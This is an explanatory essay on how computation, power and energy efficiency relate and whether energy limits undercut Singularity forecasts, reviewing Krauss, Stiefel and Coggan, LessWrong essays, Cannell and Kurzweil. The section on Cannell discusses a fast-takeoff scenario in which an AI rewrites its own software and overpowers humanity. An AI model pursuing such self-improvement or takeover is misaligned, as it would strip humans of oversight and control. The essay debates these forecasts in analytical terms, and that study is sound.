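# Computation growth, energy use and the limits of Singularity forecasts

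## How computation, power and efficiency are related

Computers turn electrical energy into calculations and heat. Since the first electronic machines of the 1940s, the number of calculations the world's computers can perform has grown roughly exponentially. Some forecasters extend that curve a few decades further and expect machine intelligence to reach a point of radical change called the technological Singularity. Critics answer that computing needs energy, and that the energy supply cannot keep doubling every year or two.

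The two sides disagree about how much more energy extra computing needs. A thousandfold increase in computing needs a thousand times as much power if energy use has to rise in proportion to computation, but it might need hardly any extra power if machines become more efficient fast enough.

### Operations, joules and watts

An operation is one elementary step of calculation, such as adding two numbers. Researchers in scientific computing and AI usually count floating-point operations (FLOP), which are additions and multiplications of numbers stored with a movable point. This format can hold both very large and very small values. The computation rate C is the number of operations per second, in FLOP/s.

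Energy is measured in joules, and lifting an apple by a metre takes about one joule. Power, P, is energy per second, and one watt is one joule per second. A watt-hour is the energy that a one-watt device uses in an hour, or 3,600 joules. News reports use both kinds of unit, giving a data centre's size in megawatts (power) and its yearly consumption in terawatt-hours (energy). Sharma's *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) converts the energy used by the world's data centres in 2024, about 415 terawatt-hours, into an average power of 47 billion watts. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing trends, puts the biggest AI data centre at about 1,037 megawatts as of November 2026. The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average.

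Energy efficiency, written η, is the number of operations a machine performs per joule. Because a watt is a joule per second, "FLOP/s per watt" and "FLOP per joule" are equivalent. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs up to 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP per joule, according to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024).

A trend in η means little unless the operations at both ends are of the same kind. An operation on 4-bit numbers takes much less work than one on 64-bit numbers, and a manufacturer's peak figure is well above what a chip sustains in use. Sharma lists 5.9 × 10¹⁰ operations per joule for the supercomputer El Capitan, sustained at 64 bits, and about 4 × 10¹³ for Nvidia's B200 chip at its 4-bit peak. Both machines date from 2024, and much of the nearly 700-fold gap comes from the differences in precision and between sustained and peak rates.

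### The identity and its growth form

Operations per second equal joules per second times operations per joule. Sharma writes this for a whole civilisation:

C = f × P × η

P is all the power available, f is the share of it that goes to computing, and η is the efficiency. The equation is true by definition, whatever the technology, so it is informative only once its terms have values. For 2024 Sharma takes P as 2.0 × 10¹³ watts, all the primary energy humanity uses; f as 0.24 per cent, the share used by data centres; and η as 10¹² FLOP per joule, a deliberately cautious value for real workloads. The product is about 4.7 × 10²² FLOP/s. This overstates the computing available for AI, because a typical facility draws 1.2 to 1.5 watts for each watt that reaches its computers, and because most of those computers do ordinary work such as serving video. Allowing for both, Sharma estimates that between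 1.8 × 10²¹ and 1.1 × 10²² FLOP/s is available for machine learning.

For forecasts the growth rates matter more than the levels. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the rate of change of that sum over time is

growth of C = growth of (f × P) + growth of η

f × P is the power spent on computing, so the growth rate of computation equals the growth rate of that power plus the growth rate of efficiency. The addition is exact for continuously compounded rates. Yearly growth factors multiply instead, so 1.5 times the power at 1.4 times the efficiency gives 2.1 times the computation.

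Real data fit this relationship about as closely as the measurements allow. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) compiled a dataset of about 500 machines and fitted trends to the leading ones from 2019 to 2025. Performance grew 2.5-fold a year, power 2.0-fold and efficiency 1.34-fold. Multiplying the last two gives 2.7 rather than 2.5, but the team fitted each trend separately, and the uncertainty range for power growth alone is 1.6 to 2.2.

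The energy elasticity of computation is the percentage rise in energy use that accompanies a one per cent rise in computation. It equals the growth rate of the electrical power used for computing divided by the growth rate of computation. An elasticity of 1 means that energy use grows as fast as computation, and 0 means that it stays flat while computation grows. For the machines in the Pilz dataset, the elasticity is about 0.76 (the logarithm of 2.0 divided by the logarithm of 2.5). Epoch AI reports that the record for computing capacity in one AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, while the record for power, which it counts separately, has doubled every ten. Dividing seven by ten gives an elasticity of 0.7 for these newer single-site figures, nearly the same as for the Pilz dataset.

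The elasticity can exceed 1. The US National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) cites an analysis of Intel processors from the i486 to the Pentium 4 that factors out improvements in manufacturing. It found that design changes increased power consumption in proportion to performance^1.73. After adjusting for manufacturing technology, a Pentium 4 was about six times as fast as an i486 but consumed 23 times the power, so it was less energy-efficient.

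### A worked example

Small differences between the growth rates of computing and efficiency have large effects on energy use. Hilbert and López (2011) found in *The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information* that the world's general-purpose computing capacity grew by 58 per cent a year between 1986 and 2007, doubling about every 1.5 years. Koomey, Berard and colleagues (2011) found in *Implications of Historical Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computing* that computations per kilowatt-hour doubled every 1.57 years from 1946 to 2009, a trend now called Koomey's law. The essay *Energy requirements of the singularity* compares these trends and notes that their effects on energy use nearly cancel.

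Computation that grows 58 per cent a year has a continuous growth rate of 0.457 (the natural logarithm of 1.58). Efficiency that doubles every 1.57 years has a rate of 0.441 (the natural logarithm of 2, divided by 1.57). The difference, 0.016, is the growth rate of the power used for computing, and at that rate power doubles in a little over 43 years.

Efficiency has since grown more slowly. Koomey and Samuel Naffziger, writing in Electronic Design in 2016, estimated that it had doubled about every 2.6 years since 2000, a growth rate of 0.267 a year. If computation still grows at 0.457 a year, the electrical power used for computing has to grow at 0.191 a year, doubling every 3.6 years.

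| Efficiency doubles every | Computing power grows by | Computing power doubles every | Elasticity | Power after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57 years | 1.6% a year | 43.5 years | 0.03 | 1.4 times |
| 2.6 years | 21% a year | 3.6 years | 0.42 | 45 times |
| never | 58% a year | 1.5 years | 1 | 9,400 times |

In every row of the table, computation reaches about 9,400 times its starting level after twenty years, and only efficiency differs. The table also shows that the 43-year doubling time for power is unreliable, because it depends on the small difference between two nearly equal growth rates. If efficiency doubles every 1.6 years instead of every 1.57, power doubles in about 29 years; if efficiency doubles every 1.5 years, power falls. The example is only an illustration, since the 58 per cent growth rate covers a period that ended in 2007 and the efficiency figures apply to machines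 at full load, while most computers spend most of their time below it.

### What "linear" can mean

The statement that energy use is linear in computation could refer to any of several claims, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

At fixed efficiency, power is proportional to computation. Adding a second rack of identical servers with the same workload doubles both. According to the National Research Council, a chip's power is the energy per instruction times the instructions per second, so the relation is linear as long as the energy per instruction stays constant. Newer servers may use a different amount of energy per instruction, so this relation alone cannot predict their power use.

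It is also easy to confuse energy that is proportional to the number of machines with energy that is proportional to computation. In the era of the personal computer, performance per machine and efficiency both doubled about every 1.5 years. The power of one PC at full load therefore stayed roughly level, and Koomey and colleagues note that one would expect the electricity use of all PCs to scale with the number of PCs. The computation those PCs could do grew far faster. (They add that laptops, flat screens and better idle modes then complicated even this expectation.)

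Proportionality over time is the empirical claim that the measured elasticity over some period was close to 1. It may hold for one decade but not the next, or for AI data centres but not for computing as a whole. The elasticity depends on how fast engineers improve η, so a past elasticity of 1 or 0 would not by itself determine future values.

The strongest version assumes that efficiency has a physical limit. If η reaches a value that no engineering can raise, every further doubling of computation will require a doubling of power. For ordinary computing, the usual candidate is the Landauer limit, the least heat that erasing one bit of information must produce. Only this version would make energy necessarily set the pace of computing, and it applies only once hardware reaches the limit.

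Even if computation rises only linearly with power, it could grow exponentially, because the energy supply could too. The energy supply has grown this way for a long time. *Energy requirements of the singularity* fits a doubling time of 44.8 years to world energy use and 19.3 years to electricity. If efficiency stopped improving and computing took a constant share of electricity, computation would double every 19.3 years, as electricity use has. That is about a thirteenth of the growth rate that Hilbert and López measured.

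Computing can also grow faster than the energy supply for a while by using a larger share of it, though this share, f, cannot exceed 1. Starting from 0.24 per cent, the share can double fewer than nine times before computers use all the energy humanity consumes, including what now goes to farming, heating and transport. At one doubling every 18 months, that would take about thirteen years.

### Moore's law and Dennard scaling

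Two regularities of chip-making, which people often confuse, explain much of why efficiency improved so quickly and why the improvement later slowed.

Moore's law describes the number of components on a chip, not its speed or energy use. In 1965, Gordon Moore noted that the number of components per chip that minimized the cost per component was doubling every year. In 1975 he changed the period to two years. The popular version, that computing performance doubles every 18 months, matches the record of personal computers well, but Koomey and colleagues point out that Moore never said it.

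The link to energy came from a separate result in 1974, when Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out what happens when engineers shrink a transistor and lower its voltage by the same factor, κ. The National Research Council gives the typical value of κ as 1.4 per generation of chips.

- Each logic gate (the small group of transistors that computes one elementary function) switches κ times as fast, and κ² times as many gates fit on the same area.
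- The energy of one switch is proportional to the capacitance, which measures how much charge the circuit has to move per volt, times the square of the voltage. Both capacitance and voltage fall by κ, so the energy per switch falls by κ³.
- The power of the whole chip changes by κ² × κ ÷ κ³, which is 1.

The new chip therefore does κ³ (about 2.7) times as much switching for the same power. While Dennard scaling held, manufacturers who followed Moore's law got this gain in efficiency along with the extra transistors.

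Chip designers almost stopped reducing voltage around 2005 because of leakage current. A transistor that is switched off still leaks a little current because thermal motion carries some electrons over the energy barrier that should stop them. Lowering the threshold voltage, at which the transistor turns on, lowers that barrier, and each reduction of 100 millivolts raises the leakage about tenfold. Designers could ignore the leakage when thresholds were near 800 millivolts, but by the time chips had 90-nanometre features, it had become a noticeable part of total power. With the voltage constant, the energy per switch falls only as fast as the capacitance, by a factor of κ instead of κ³, so each new generation is 1.4 times as efficient as the last instead of 2.7 times.

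Transistor counts kept rising after this change, in line with Moore's law, but a chip with twice the transistors could no longer run all of them at full speed within the same power budget. In the growth identity, efficiency was now contributing less, so power had to contribute more unless engineers found other ways to improve efficiency. They had some success by putting many simpler processors on one chip, building chips for a single kind of task and using lower-precision arithmetic. Epoch AI finds that the efficiency of leading AI chips has grown by about 40 per cent a year, which doubles it about every two years. That is faster than the general trend since 2000 but slower than the trend before then.

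### What a Singularity-style projection extrapolates

A Singularity-style projection is a forecast that extends accelerating growth in computing or machine intelligence to a point of radical change, often dated near the middle of this century. Ray Kurzweil's is the best known. The word "singularity" is used loosely, and *Energy requirements of the singularity* distinguishes nine meanings, including accelerating change, an intelligence explosion, the emergence of superintelligence, a horizon beyond which prediction fails, and infinite progress. Their energy needs differ widely. Accelerating change could occur while energy use falls if efficiency grew even faster, a prediction horizon has no particular energy requirement, and infinite progress is not normally possible in a physical universe. The essay leaves open how much energy an intelligence explosion would need, since superintelligence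 might require only modest computing and clever insights, or an enormous, energy-intensive search.

It therefore matters which curve a forecaster extends. Many of the charts show operations per dollar, which energy affects only through its price. That price still sets a limit, because a buyer would have to pay for electricity even if the chips were free. At 10¹² FLOP per joule and an assumed ten cents per kilowatt-hour, a dollar buys ten kilowatt-hours, or 36 million joules, enough for at most 3.6 × 10¹⁹ operations. Once hardware is so cheap that electricity makes up most of the cost, operations per dollar can grow only as fast as efficiency rises or energy gets cheaper.

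The identity applies directly to total operations, but estimating them from operations per dollar requires an assumption about spending, which can account for most of the growth. Pilz and colleagues found that the hardware cost of leading AI supercomputers grew 1.9-fold a year while their performance grew 2.5-fold. Performance per dollar of hardware therefore rose only about 1.3-fold a year (2.5 divided by 1.9), and the rest of the growth came from bigger budgets.

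Other forecasts extrapolate what machines can do. They must also assume how much computation a given ability takes, and that amount can fall, because better software can get the same result from fewer operations. A limit on energy restricts what machines can do only to the extent that their abilities depend on computation.

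## The argument that energy will stop exponential computing

A human brain runs on 10 to 20 watts. By some estimates, a computer that did the same work with present technology would need as much power as a large country, or as all of humanity. People who expect energy to end exponential computing start from this gap. They add that each doubling of efficiency takes years and tends to get harder, and that the energy supply grows too slowly to compensate. If all three claims are right, growth in computing will slow long before machines reach the abilities a Singularity requires.

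### Krauss's 120 years

In *What, Me Worry?*, the physicist Lawrence Krauss (2015) estimated that a computer with the storage and processing capability of the human mind would need more than 10 terawatts (10¹³ watts) at the efficiency of the time, within a factor of two of all the power humanity uses. The brain needs about 10 watts, so the computer would be less efficient by a factor of 10¹². Operations per watt had been doubling about every three years. At that rate, matching the brain's efficiency would take 40 doublings, or 120 years, since 10¹² is close to 2⁴⁰.

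Krauss doubted that engineers could manage 40 doublings without an essential change in how computers compute, because each doubling takes a fairly radical change in technology. He concluded that thinking machines will need a new architecture and will not compete with conscious minds soon, though he saw no other obstacle in principle.

The calculation is correct, but the result depends on the doubling time. Forty doublings take 63 years at the 1.57 years of Koomey's law, and 104 years at the 2.6 years that Koomey and Naffziger estimated for the period since 2000. Anders Sandberg, who also wrote *Energy requirements of the singularity*, replied to Krauss in *Energetics of the brain and AI* and corrected his doubling time from three years to 1.57, but the later estimate of 2.6 years is closer to Krauss's figure.

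The choice of target matters more, because Krauss calculated when a computer will be as *efficient* as a brain, while a Singularity forecast depends on when one will be as *capable*. A machine that capable need not run on 10 watts. If its owners will pay for 10 megawatts, the gap shrinks from a factor of 10¹² to 10⁶. At one gigawatt, roughly the power used by the largest AI data centre today, it is 10⁴.

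| Power the owners accept | Doublings needed | Years at 1.57 per doubling | Years at 2.6 | Years at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 watts | 40 | 63 | 104 | 120 |
| 10 megawatts | 20 | 31 | 52 | 60 |
| 1 gigawatt | 13 | 21 | 35 | 40 |

Even with Krauss's figures of 10 terawatts and a three-year doubling time, a machine with the capacity of a human mind would run on a gigawatt by around 2055, which is within the range of many Singularity forecasts.

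Krauss did not explain the 10-terawatt figure. Sandberg calculated how much computing it implies. Using an average of 25 billionths of a joule per operation, he got 4 × 10²⁰ operations per second for the brain. That average seems to contain a mistake, because it assumes that computers draw 2.5 terawatts, the world's whole electricity output. In an earlier essay, Sandberg had put general-purpose computing at about a twenty-second of that. With the smaller figure, an operation uses about a billionth of a joule, and 10 terawatts implies about 10²² operations per second for the brain. Sandberg got the same result using the efficiency of graphics processors.

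Both figures are high. Sandberg cites a median of 10¹⁸ operations per second from a collection of published estimates. At a billionth of a joule per operation, that takes one gigawatt instead of 10 terawatts. He also points out that graphics processors could already transcribe speech fairly well. If Krauss were right, such a processor would have about 10⁻¹¹ of a brain's capacity, but speech recognition surely makes up a larger share of what a brain does.

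The Landauer limit gives another check. At body temperature, erasing a bit takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a 20-watt brain can erase no more than about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. (Sandberg gives 1.6 × 10²², from a value for the limit that is less than half the standard one.) Krauss's computer would therefore perform about as many complete operations per second as the brain could erase single bits. This is possible because simulating a physical process can take far more operations than the number of bits the process erases. But it suggests that 10 terawatts would be enough to imitate the brain's physics in detail, which may be much more than is needed to match what the brain accomplishes.

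Sandberg mainly objects to the assumption that a human and a machine need the same amount of energy for the same task. A detailed model of a neuron, the Hodgkin-Huxley model, takes about 1,200 floating-point operations to simulate one millisecond. A simpler model by Eugene Izhikevich takes 13 and may reproduce the behaviour that matters. That would save about two orders of magnitude, and Sandberg expects special-purpose hardware to save one or two more. Together, these savings would cut Krauss's 10 terawatts to between 1 and 10 gigawatts. Some tasks allow much larger savings. For example, a computer sorts a list of a thousand items almost instantly, while a person needs about an hour.

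Sandberg and Krauss hardly disagree about architecture. Sandberg objects that few AI developers feel bound to current designs, but Krauss himself says new ones will be necessary. They differ on whether the need for new designs is reassuring. Sandberg notes that people can worry about superintelligence without believing it is coming soon, and that ruling it out requires a tighter limit than energy estimates can provide.

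Computing hardware has become more energy-efficient since 2015. Sharma's cautious value for real workloads in 2024 is 10¹² FLOP per joule. At that efficiency, 10²² FLOP/s requires 10 gigawatts, a thousandth of Krauss's figure. Part of this drop comes from AI chips using low-precision arithmetic, so it overstates the improvement at equal precision.

### An energy equation for superintelligence

Klaus Stiefel and Jay Coggan of the NeuroLinx Research Institute in California have worked out a more elaborate version of the argument. Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, conclude that a superintelligence is "highly unlikely in the foreseeable future" on current computer architectures. They do not think it impossible in principle, and they suggest that machines built from organic molecules might manage it. Their estimate multiplies four terms:

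E(superintelligence) = E(brain) × f × G × s

- E(brain) is the power of one human brain, 12 watts.
- f is the number of times more energy a computer needs than a brain for the same work. They set it at 2.7 × 10¹³.
- G is the number of human brains the machine has to match. They use 8 billion, because human achievements come from groups.
- s is the margin by which it has to surpass them. They use 3, because a chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of a human's.

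The product is 7.78 × 10²⁴ watts, about 2 per cent of the Sun's total output. For a machine that only has to surpass one person, they set G to 1 and get 9.7 × 10¹⁴ watts, about 800 times the generating capacity of the United States.

The argument depends almost entirely on f, which Stiefel and Coggan derive from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse brain in biological detail. Simulating 10 million neurons took 270 kilowatts. A human brain has 10,000 times as many neurons, so at the same power per neuron it would take 2.7 gigawatts. The simulation also took over eight hours to simulate one second of activity, which is about 30,000 times slower than a real brain, so they multiply by that factor too.

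The paper uses a ratio of 9 × 10⁸, but dividing 2.7 gigawatts by 12 watts gives 2.25 × 10⁸, a quarter as much. With the smaller ratio, the machine that surpasses one person would need 2.4 × 10¹⁴ watts. That is still about twelve times humanity's entire energy use, so the correction alone does not make the superintelligence feasible.

A more serious problem is a concession that Stiefel and Coggan make. They accept that a computer might reproduce what a brain does without copying its biological detail, and that this might cut the power needed by a factor of 1,000. They say this would reduce the problem without solving it. But dividing their own figure for one person by 1,000 gives 0.97 terawatts, which is less than the 1.2 terawatts they quote for US capacity. Correcting the arithmetical error as well brings it down to about 240 gigawatts, a fifth of US capacity. A machine that used this much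 power would be gigantic, but the figure contradicts their claim that any reasonable assumptions put the requirement orders of magnitude above the power of a large industrial country.

The preprint, *A Hard Energy Use Limit of Artificial Superintelligence*, shows how loosely the evidence constrains the other terms. In it, the machine competes with 8 million brains instead of 8 billion, on the reasoning that about 1 per cent of people spend a tenth of their lives planning and coordinating for the rest. It also sets the simulation's slowdown at 300,000, ten times the published value. The result is 7.78 × 10²² watts, a hundredth of the later figure. The preprint's optimistic case includes the thousandfold saving and comes to 10¹³ watts, while the published optimistic case leaves the saving out. Stiefel and Coggan acknowledge the uncertainty, comparing their formula to the Drake equation, which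 estimates the number of civilisations in the galaxy from a string of uncertain factors, and inviting readers to try other values.

The argument explicitly assumes that a machine can equal human intelligence only by carrying out computation of the same complexity, and that clever programming offers no shortcut. It then measures that complexity by the energy a chip needs to imitate neurons. The same method gives an absurd result in reverse. A person who takes ten seconds to multiply two numbers uses 120 joules of brain energy, while an H100 chip performs up to 1.4 × 10¹² operations per joule, which would make the chip over 10¹⁴ times as efficient as the brain. Brains and chips are both very inefficient at imitating each other, and neither ratio shows how much energy a computer would need to do science or run a company by its own methods.

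Stiefel and Coggan regard their figure as a lower bound because the simulation omits much of what happens inside cells. This is a good reason to expect that detailed brain simulation will continue to require a lot of energy, but it matters for superintelligence only if intelligence depends on those details. They assume that it does without offering much evidence.

### Rising energy bills and diminishing returns

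Two essays posted on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, make the more modest argument that AI will keep improving until extra computing becomes too expensive for what it adds.

*The next AI winter will be due to energy costs* (2020) predicts a period of slower AI progress. Chips made in 2020 used about 1,175 times the Landauer limit in energy for each transistor switch. At the current pace of improvement, chips would reach the limit in about 20 years, or in about ten after allowing for losses in their wiring. The energy cost of a computation could fall from $1,000 today to about $1, but no further. The essay estimates that training GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, would have cost $5 million at market prices, and the energy alone $350,000. Hardware at the limit would allow a training run a thousand times larger for the same energy bill. After that, developers would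 need better algorithms or an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

Energy was also not yet the main cost in these figures, at 7 per cent of the total. And the possible improvement per useful operation may be larger than the factor of 1,175 per transistor switch. One commenter compared a PlayStation 5, which performs about 10¹³ operations per second on 200 watts, with an ideal machine using the same power. The ideal machine could erase about 10¹⁰ bits for every operation of the console. Even after allowing for known inefficiencies, this left about a million erasures per floating-point operation, which seemed excessive to the commenter. The essay concedes that chips use more transistors than a calculation requires, to gain speed, and that designers could give up some speed for efficiency.

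Other commenters rejected the idea that AI improves mainly through more computing. One cited OpenAI's finding that training for a standard image-recognition test had become 44 times as efficient in seven years. Another calculated that the United States receives 10,000 to 100,000 times as much power from sunlight as its computers use, and expected AI to draw on more of that sunlight.

*Why the technological singularity by AGI may never happen* (2021), by a forum user called hippke, makes a complementary argument about diminishing returns. It assumes that the Landauer limit will hold in practice, with energy costing about one euro per 10²² FLOP, and that intelligence rises less than in proportion to computation. Hippke gives the first assumption a 90 per cent probability and the second about 80 per cent. Getting the same answer in half the time takes more than twice the energy, because power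 rises steeply with clock speed and parts of most tasks are hard to split between processors, so ten copies of a machine don't finish most jobs ten times as fast. If a machine with an intelligence of 200 points uses one kilowatt, a few more points might take ten kilowatts. Exponential improvement would then probably break down before a singularity.

Few of the commenters disputed that returns diminish, but they asked why the curve should flatten so close to the human level. One said that the assumptions imply only that growth ends at some point, and that ten doublings beyond human intelligence would be a singularity even if growth then stopped. Another compared humans with gorillas, which have 56 per cent as many neurons in the cortex. Humans are far more than twice as useful economically, so a small gain in intelligence may be worth a great deal.

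Commenters also used the brain as evidence of what is physically possible. By the age of 20, a person's brain has used about 3 megawatt-hours, which costs about $300 at ten cents per kilowatt-hour (the comment says $30). It must therefore be physically possible to train a human-level intelligence on that much energy. When hippke answered that evolution had already used energy to develop much of the brain's design, the commenter replied that this has no bearing on fundamental limits. That is true, but it doesn't settle how much energy engineers will use before they find a design as good.

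Another reply was that a machine could be 10,000 times less efficient than the brain and still cost less in electricity than the minimum wage in many countries. That factor is too large. At 10,000 times the brain's 20 watts, the machine would use 200 kilowatts, which costs $20 an hour at ten cents per kilowatt-hour, more than most minimum wages. A machine using 1,000 times the brain's power would cost $2 an hour, which is less than the minimum wage in most rich countries.

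### Cannell on brain efficiency and fast takeoff

Jacob Cannell uses energy to argue against one kind of Singularity, the fast takeoff, in which a human-level AI rewrites its own software, improves its efficiency by many orders of magnitude and overtakes humanity within days or even hours. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, expects a fast takeoff, partly because he estimates that the brain computes about half a million times less efficiently than the thermodynamic limit allows.

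Cannell (2023), in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, replies that the brain is already close to the limit for its kind of computer. A synapse, the junction between two neurons, performs something like an analogue multiplication, which takes far more energy than flipping a bit. Sending signals along the brain's wiring takes energy too. Cannell also argues that if the brain were a million times worse than physics allows, chips should have overtaken it easily, yet miniaturisation is running out while the brain is still ahead. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023) reports that he had claimed in an earlier post that the brain lies at a physical frontier for speed, energy efficiency and memory bandwidth. If so, an AI on ordinary hardware would have little room to improve on it.

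*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023) soon challenged the physical claim, arguing that the obstacles Cannell describes are engineering problems. He multiplies the energy needed to erase a bit by about 50 to make the erasure reliable, but a device can in principle recover most of that energy. His energy estimate for the equivalent of an 8-bit multiplication is nearly 20,000 times the minimum for doing it digitally. Moving a bit has no minimum energy requirement, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy.

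Cannell answered that he had always meant conventional, irreversible computers, which do lose this energy, and agreed that he should say so each time. The narrower claim is easier to defend, but it no longer rests on thermodynamics alone, because it depends on what engineers will find practical.

Cannell's critics say that even if he is right about efficiency, a superintelligence could simply be bigger than a brain. The first commenter under his post imagined one the size of a factory, and thought the output of a single power station would be enough to overpower humanity. This objection is hard to dismiss, because a one-gigawatt plant could run 50,000 machines with the capacity of a human brain even if each used 20 kilowatts, a thousand times a brain's power. Another participant pointed out that an AI slightly smarter than humans might design better hardware for itself, so ruling out improvement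 through software would not be enough.

Cannell responded that Nvidia did not yet make a million high-end graphics processors a year, and that even a tenfold increase would take a while. This is a reasonable argument against a takeoff in days, but it concerns the supply of chips rather than energy. Cannell also does not expect growth to stop. His own model has mostly smooth progress leading to a singularity in about 2048, a prospect that Krauss and Stiefel and Coggan consider remote.

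### Forecasts that computing would use up the electricity supply

Other writers have extrapolated the energy use of computing directly, without reference to the brain. Their forecasts have dates, so we can compare them with what has happened so far.

In 1999 Peter Huber and Mark Mills wrote in Forbes that half of the US electric grid could be powering the digital economy within a decade. They estimated that the internet already used 8 per cent of US electricity. Jonathan Koomey and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that estimate about eight times too high. Koomey later estimated that data centres used around 2 per cent of US electricity in 2010. Because Huber and Mills had started from an inflated figure, no plausible growth rate would have made their forecast correct.

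Rafael Lahoz-Beltra (2014), in *The 'crisis of noosphere' as a limiting factor*, predicted that the internet would consume all the world's electricity by 2062, before civilisation could reach a singularity. "Noosphere" is an old term for the sphere of human thought, which he equated with the internet. He started from an estimate that the internet used the output of 30 nuclear power stations, or 2 per cent of world electricity, so 1,500 stations would equal the world's whole supply. He combined this with the assumption that stored data doubles every two years.

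The date does not follow from the growth in data. Lahoz-Beltra gives 990 power stations for 2045 and 1,500 for 2062, which exactly matches adding 30 a year from 2012. But his figure for the data stored in 2045 implies that data doubles every year. Data would then grow about 4 billion-fold while power grew 33-fold, so the energy needed per byte would have to fall by a factor of about 130 million. Lahoz-Beltra claims to assume current technology, but his figures imply that efficiency improves faster than it would under Koomey's law.

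If efficiency had stayed fixed and data had doubled every two years, demand would have grown 50-fold in a little over eleven years and used up the 2012 electricity supply by about 2024. Data centres actually drew an average of 47 gigawatts in 2024, according to Sharma's figures. Lahoz-Beltra's straight line gives about 360 gigawatts for that year, taking a power station as one gigawatt, and fixed efficiency gives 1,500. The comparison is inexact because the internet also includes networks and users' devices, but these cannot plausibly account for such a large gap. Scientific American's *The AI Boom Could Use a Shocking Amount of Electricity* cites an International Energy Agency estimate that data centres use 1 to 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity.

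The third forecast came from the Semiconductor Industry Association, which warned in a 2015 report that computing "will not be sustainable by 2040" because it would need more energy than the world produces. According to the news site ZME Science, the graph behind the warning shows the energy needs of computing, at the efficiency of present systems, overtaking world energy production somewhere between 2030 and 2040. The association added that preventing this would take technology several orders of magnitude more efficient than the best estimates for mainstream chips, and called for coordinated research into new materials, devices and architectures. It was describing what would happen if engineers failed to improve their designs, which is a weaker claim than the headlines suggested.

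The projected dates for computing to use all of humanity's energy are still ahead, but its share would have to grow very quickly to meet them. For data centres alone to get there by 2040, their share would have to double about every 22 months from its 2024 level. To get there by 2030, it would have to double every eight months. Including computing outside data centres raises the starting share, but probably not by enough to make the 2030 date plausible.

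### When fixed efficiency is a fair assumption

Most of these calculations hold efficiency constant or let it improve slowly, and the resulting error compounds. If efficiency doubles every 2.6 years, a forecast that holds it constant overstates energy use by a factor of 1.7 after two years, 14 after ten and nearly 800 after 25. Krauss, however, allows for steady improvement, and his result depends more on the machine he chose for his estimate.

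Treating the energy efficiency of chips as fixed is a reasonable approximation over a year or two. A utility that has to connect a new data centre knows roughly which chips will go into it, and more efficient chips five years later will not reduce the load on opening day. Communications of the ACM reports that Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft are using existing semiconductor technology to build data centres that need gigawatts of power instead of megawatts, and that ageing US grids may struggle to supply them.

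The assumption also causes only limited error where computation grows much faster than efficiency. For the leading AI supercomputers that Pilz and colleagues studied, a forecast that energy use would grow in proportion to computation would have been about 25 per cent too high after one year and three times the actual figure after five.

Over several decades, assuming constant energy efficiency is fair only for hardware at a physical limit. Even then, an extrapolation that ends with computers using all the world's electricity mainly shows that the trend must break. Long before that point, buyers of computing would have to outbid heating, transport and industry for power, which would give them a strong reason to use less.

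## The argument that efficiency will keep computing ahead of energy

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil agrees that computing takes energy and that exponential trends eventually end, but he thinks the end is a long way off. He expects the energy per operation to fall so far that an enormous increase in computing will add only modestly to energy use, and he expects solar power to supply the extra energy. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, also believes a Singularity is under way, but he relies less on efficiency and more on a growing supply of energy.

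### How Kurzweil arrives at 2045

Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, compares the computing that the world buys each year with the capacity of all human brains.

1. Reproducing what one brain does takes 10¹⁶ calculations per second. Kurzweil rounds the world's population up to ten billion, so all human brains together come to 10²⁶.
2. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second.
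3. The world spent more than $100 billion a year on computing when the book appeared, and Kurzweil expects $1 trillion a year by 2030. A trillion dollars is a billion lots of $1,000, so a year's purchases will provide 10²⁶ calculations per second, as much as all human brains.
4. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ calculations per second. A year's purchases will then provide 10³⁵, a billion times as much as all human brains.

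Kurzweil dates the Singularity to 2045, when he expects a billionfold expansion of intelligence. He rejects the early 2030s because machines that only match human brains would not yet expand intelligence profoundly. The research group AI Impacts, in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, found it unclear why the later event would transform the world and the earlier one would not. The group also noticed that Kurzweil counts one year's production of computers instead of all the computers in use, though this matters little if hardware lasts only a few years. Kurzweil argues that the software will be ready because knowledge of the brain is growing exponentially, but he does not work out how many years that will take.

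The date depends heavily on how much computing $1,000 will buy. Kurzweil says a personal computer in 2005 could perform at least 10⁹ calculations per second. Getting from there to 10²⁶ by 2045 takes 56 doublings in 40 years, or one every eight or nine months. Elsewhere in the same chapter, he predicts that $1,000 of computing will exceed the processing power of all human brains in 2050.

In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil keeps 2045 as the date of the Singularity and considers the forecast on schedule. He now describes the Singularity as the point when people with brains connected to computers extend their minds "many millions-fold". This figure applies to each person's mind, so it does not simply replace the earlier billionfold figure for the whole world. He also reports that, after inflation, a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing as it did in 2005, and that this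 amount doubles about every 16 months.

Doubling every sixteen months is fast, but it is about half the speed that the 2005 calculation requires. At that pace, $1,000 would buy 10²⁶ calculations per second in about 2080. If the starting figure of 10⁹ was ten times too low, the date would be only four or five years earlier. This shortfall is unrelated to energy, though it makes the energy problem easier because computing that grows more slowly needs less power.

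### Energy in Kurzweil's forecast

In the 2005 book, Kurzweil treats energy as a major factor in the limits of computing. He begins with a chart showing an exponential fall in the power needed for a million instructions per second. He expects parallel processing to continue the trend. A slower processor can run at a lower voltage, so many slow processors can do the work of one fast processor using less energy. The brain works this way, with about a hundred trillion slow connections that stay cool. But chip designers almost stopped reducing voltage around the time the book came out, so this source of savings was already shrinking.

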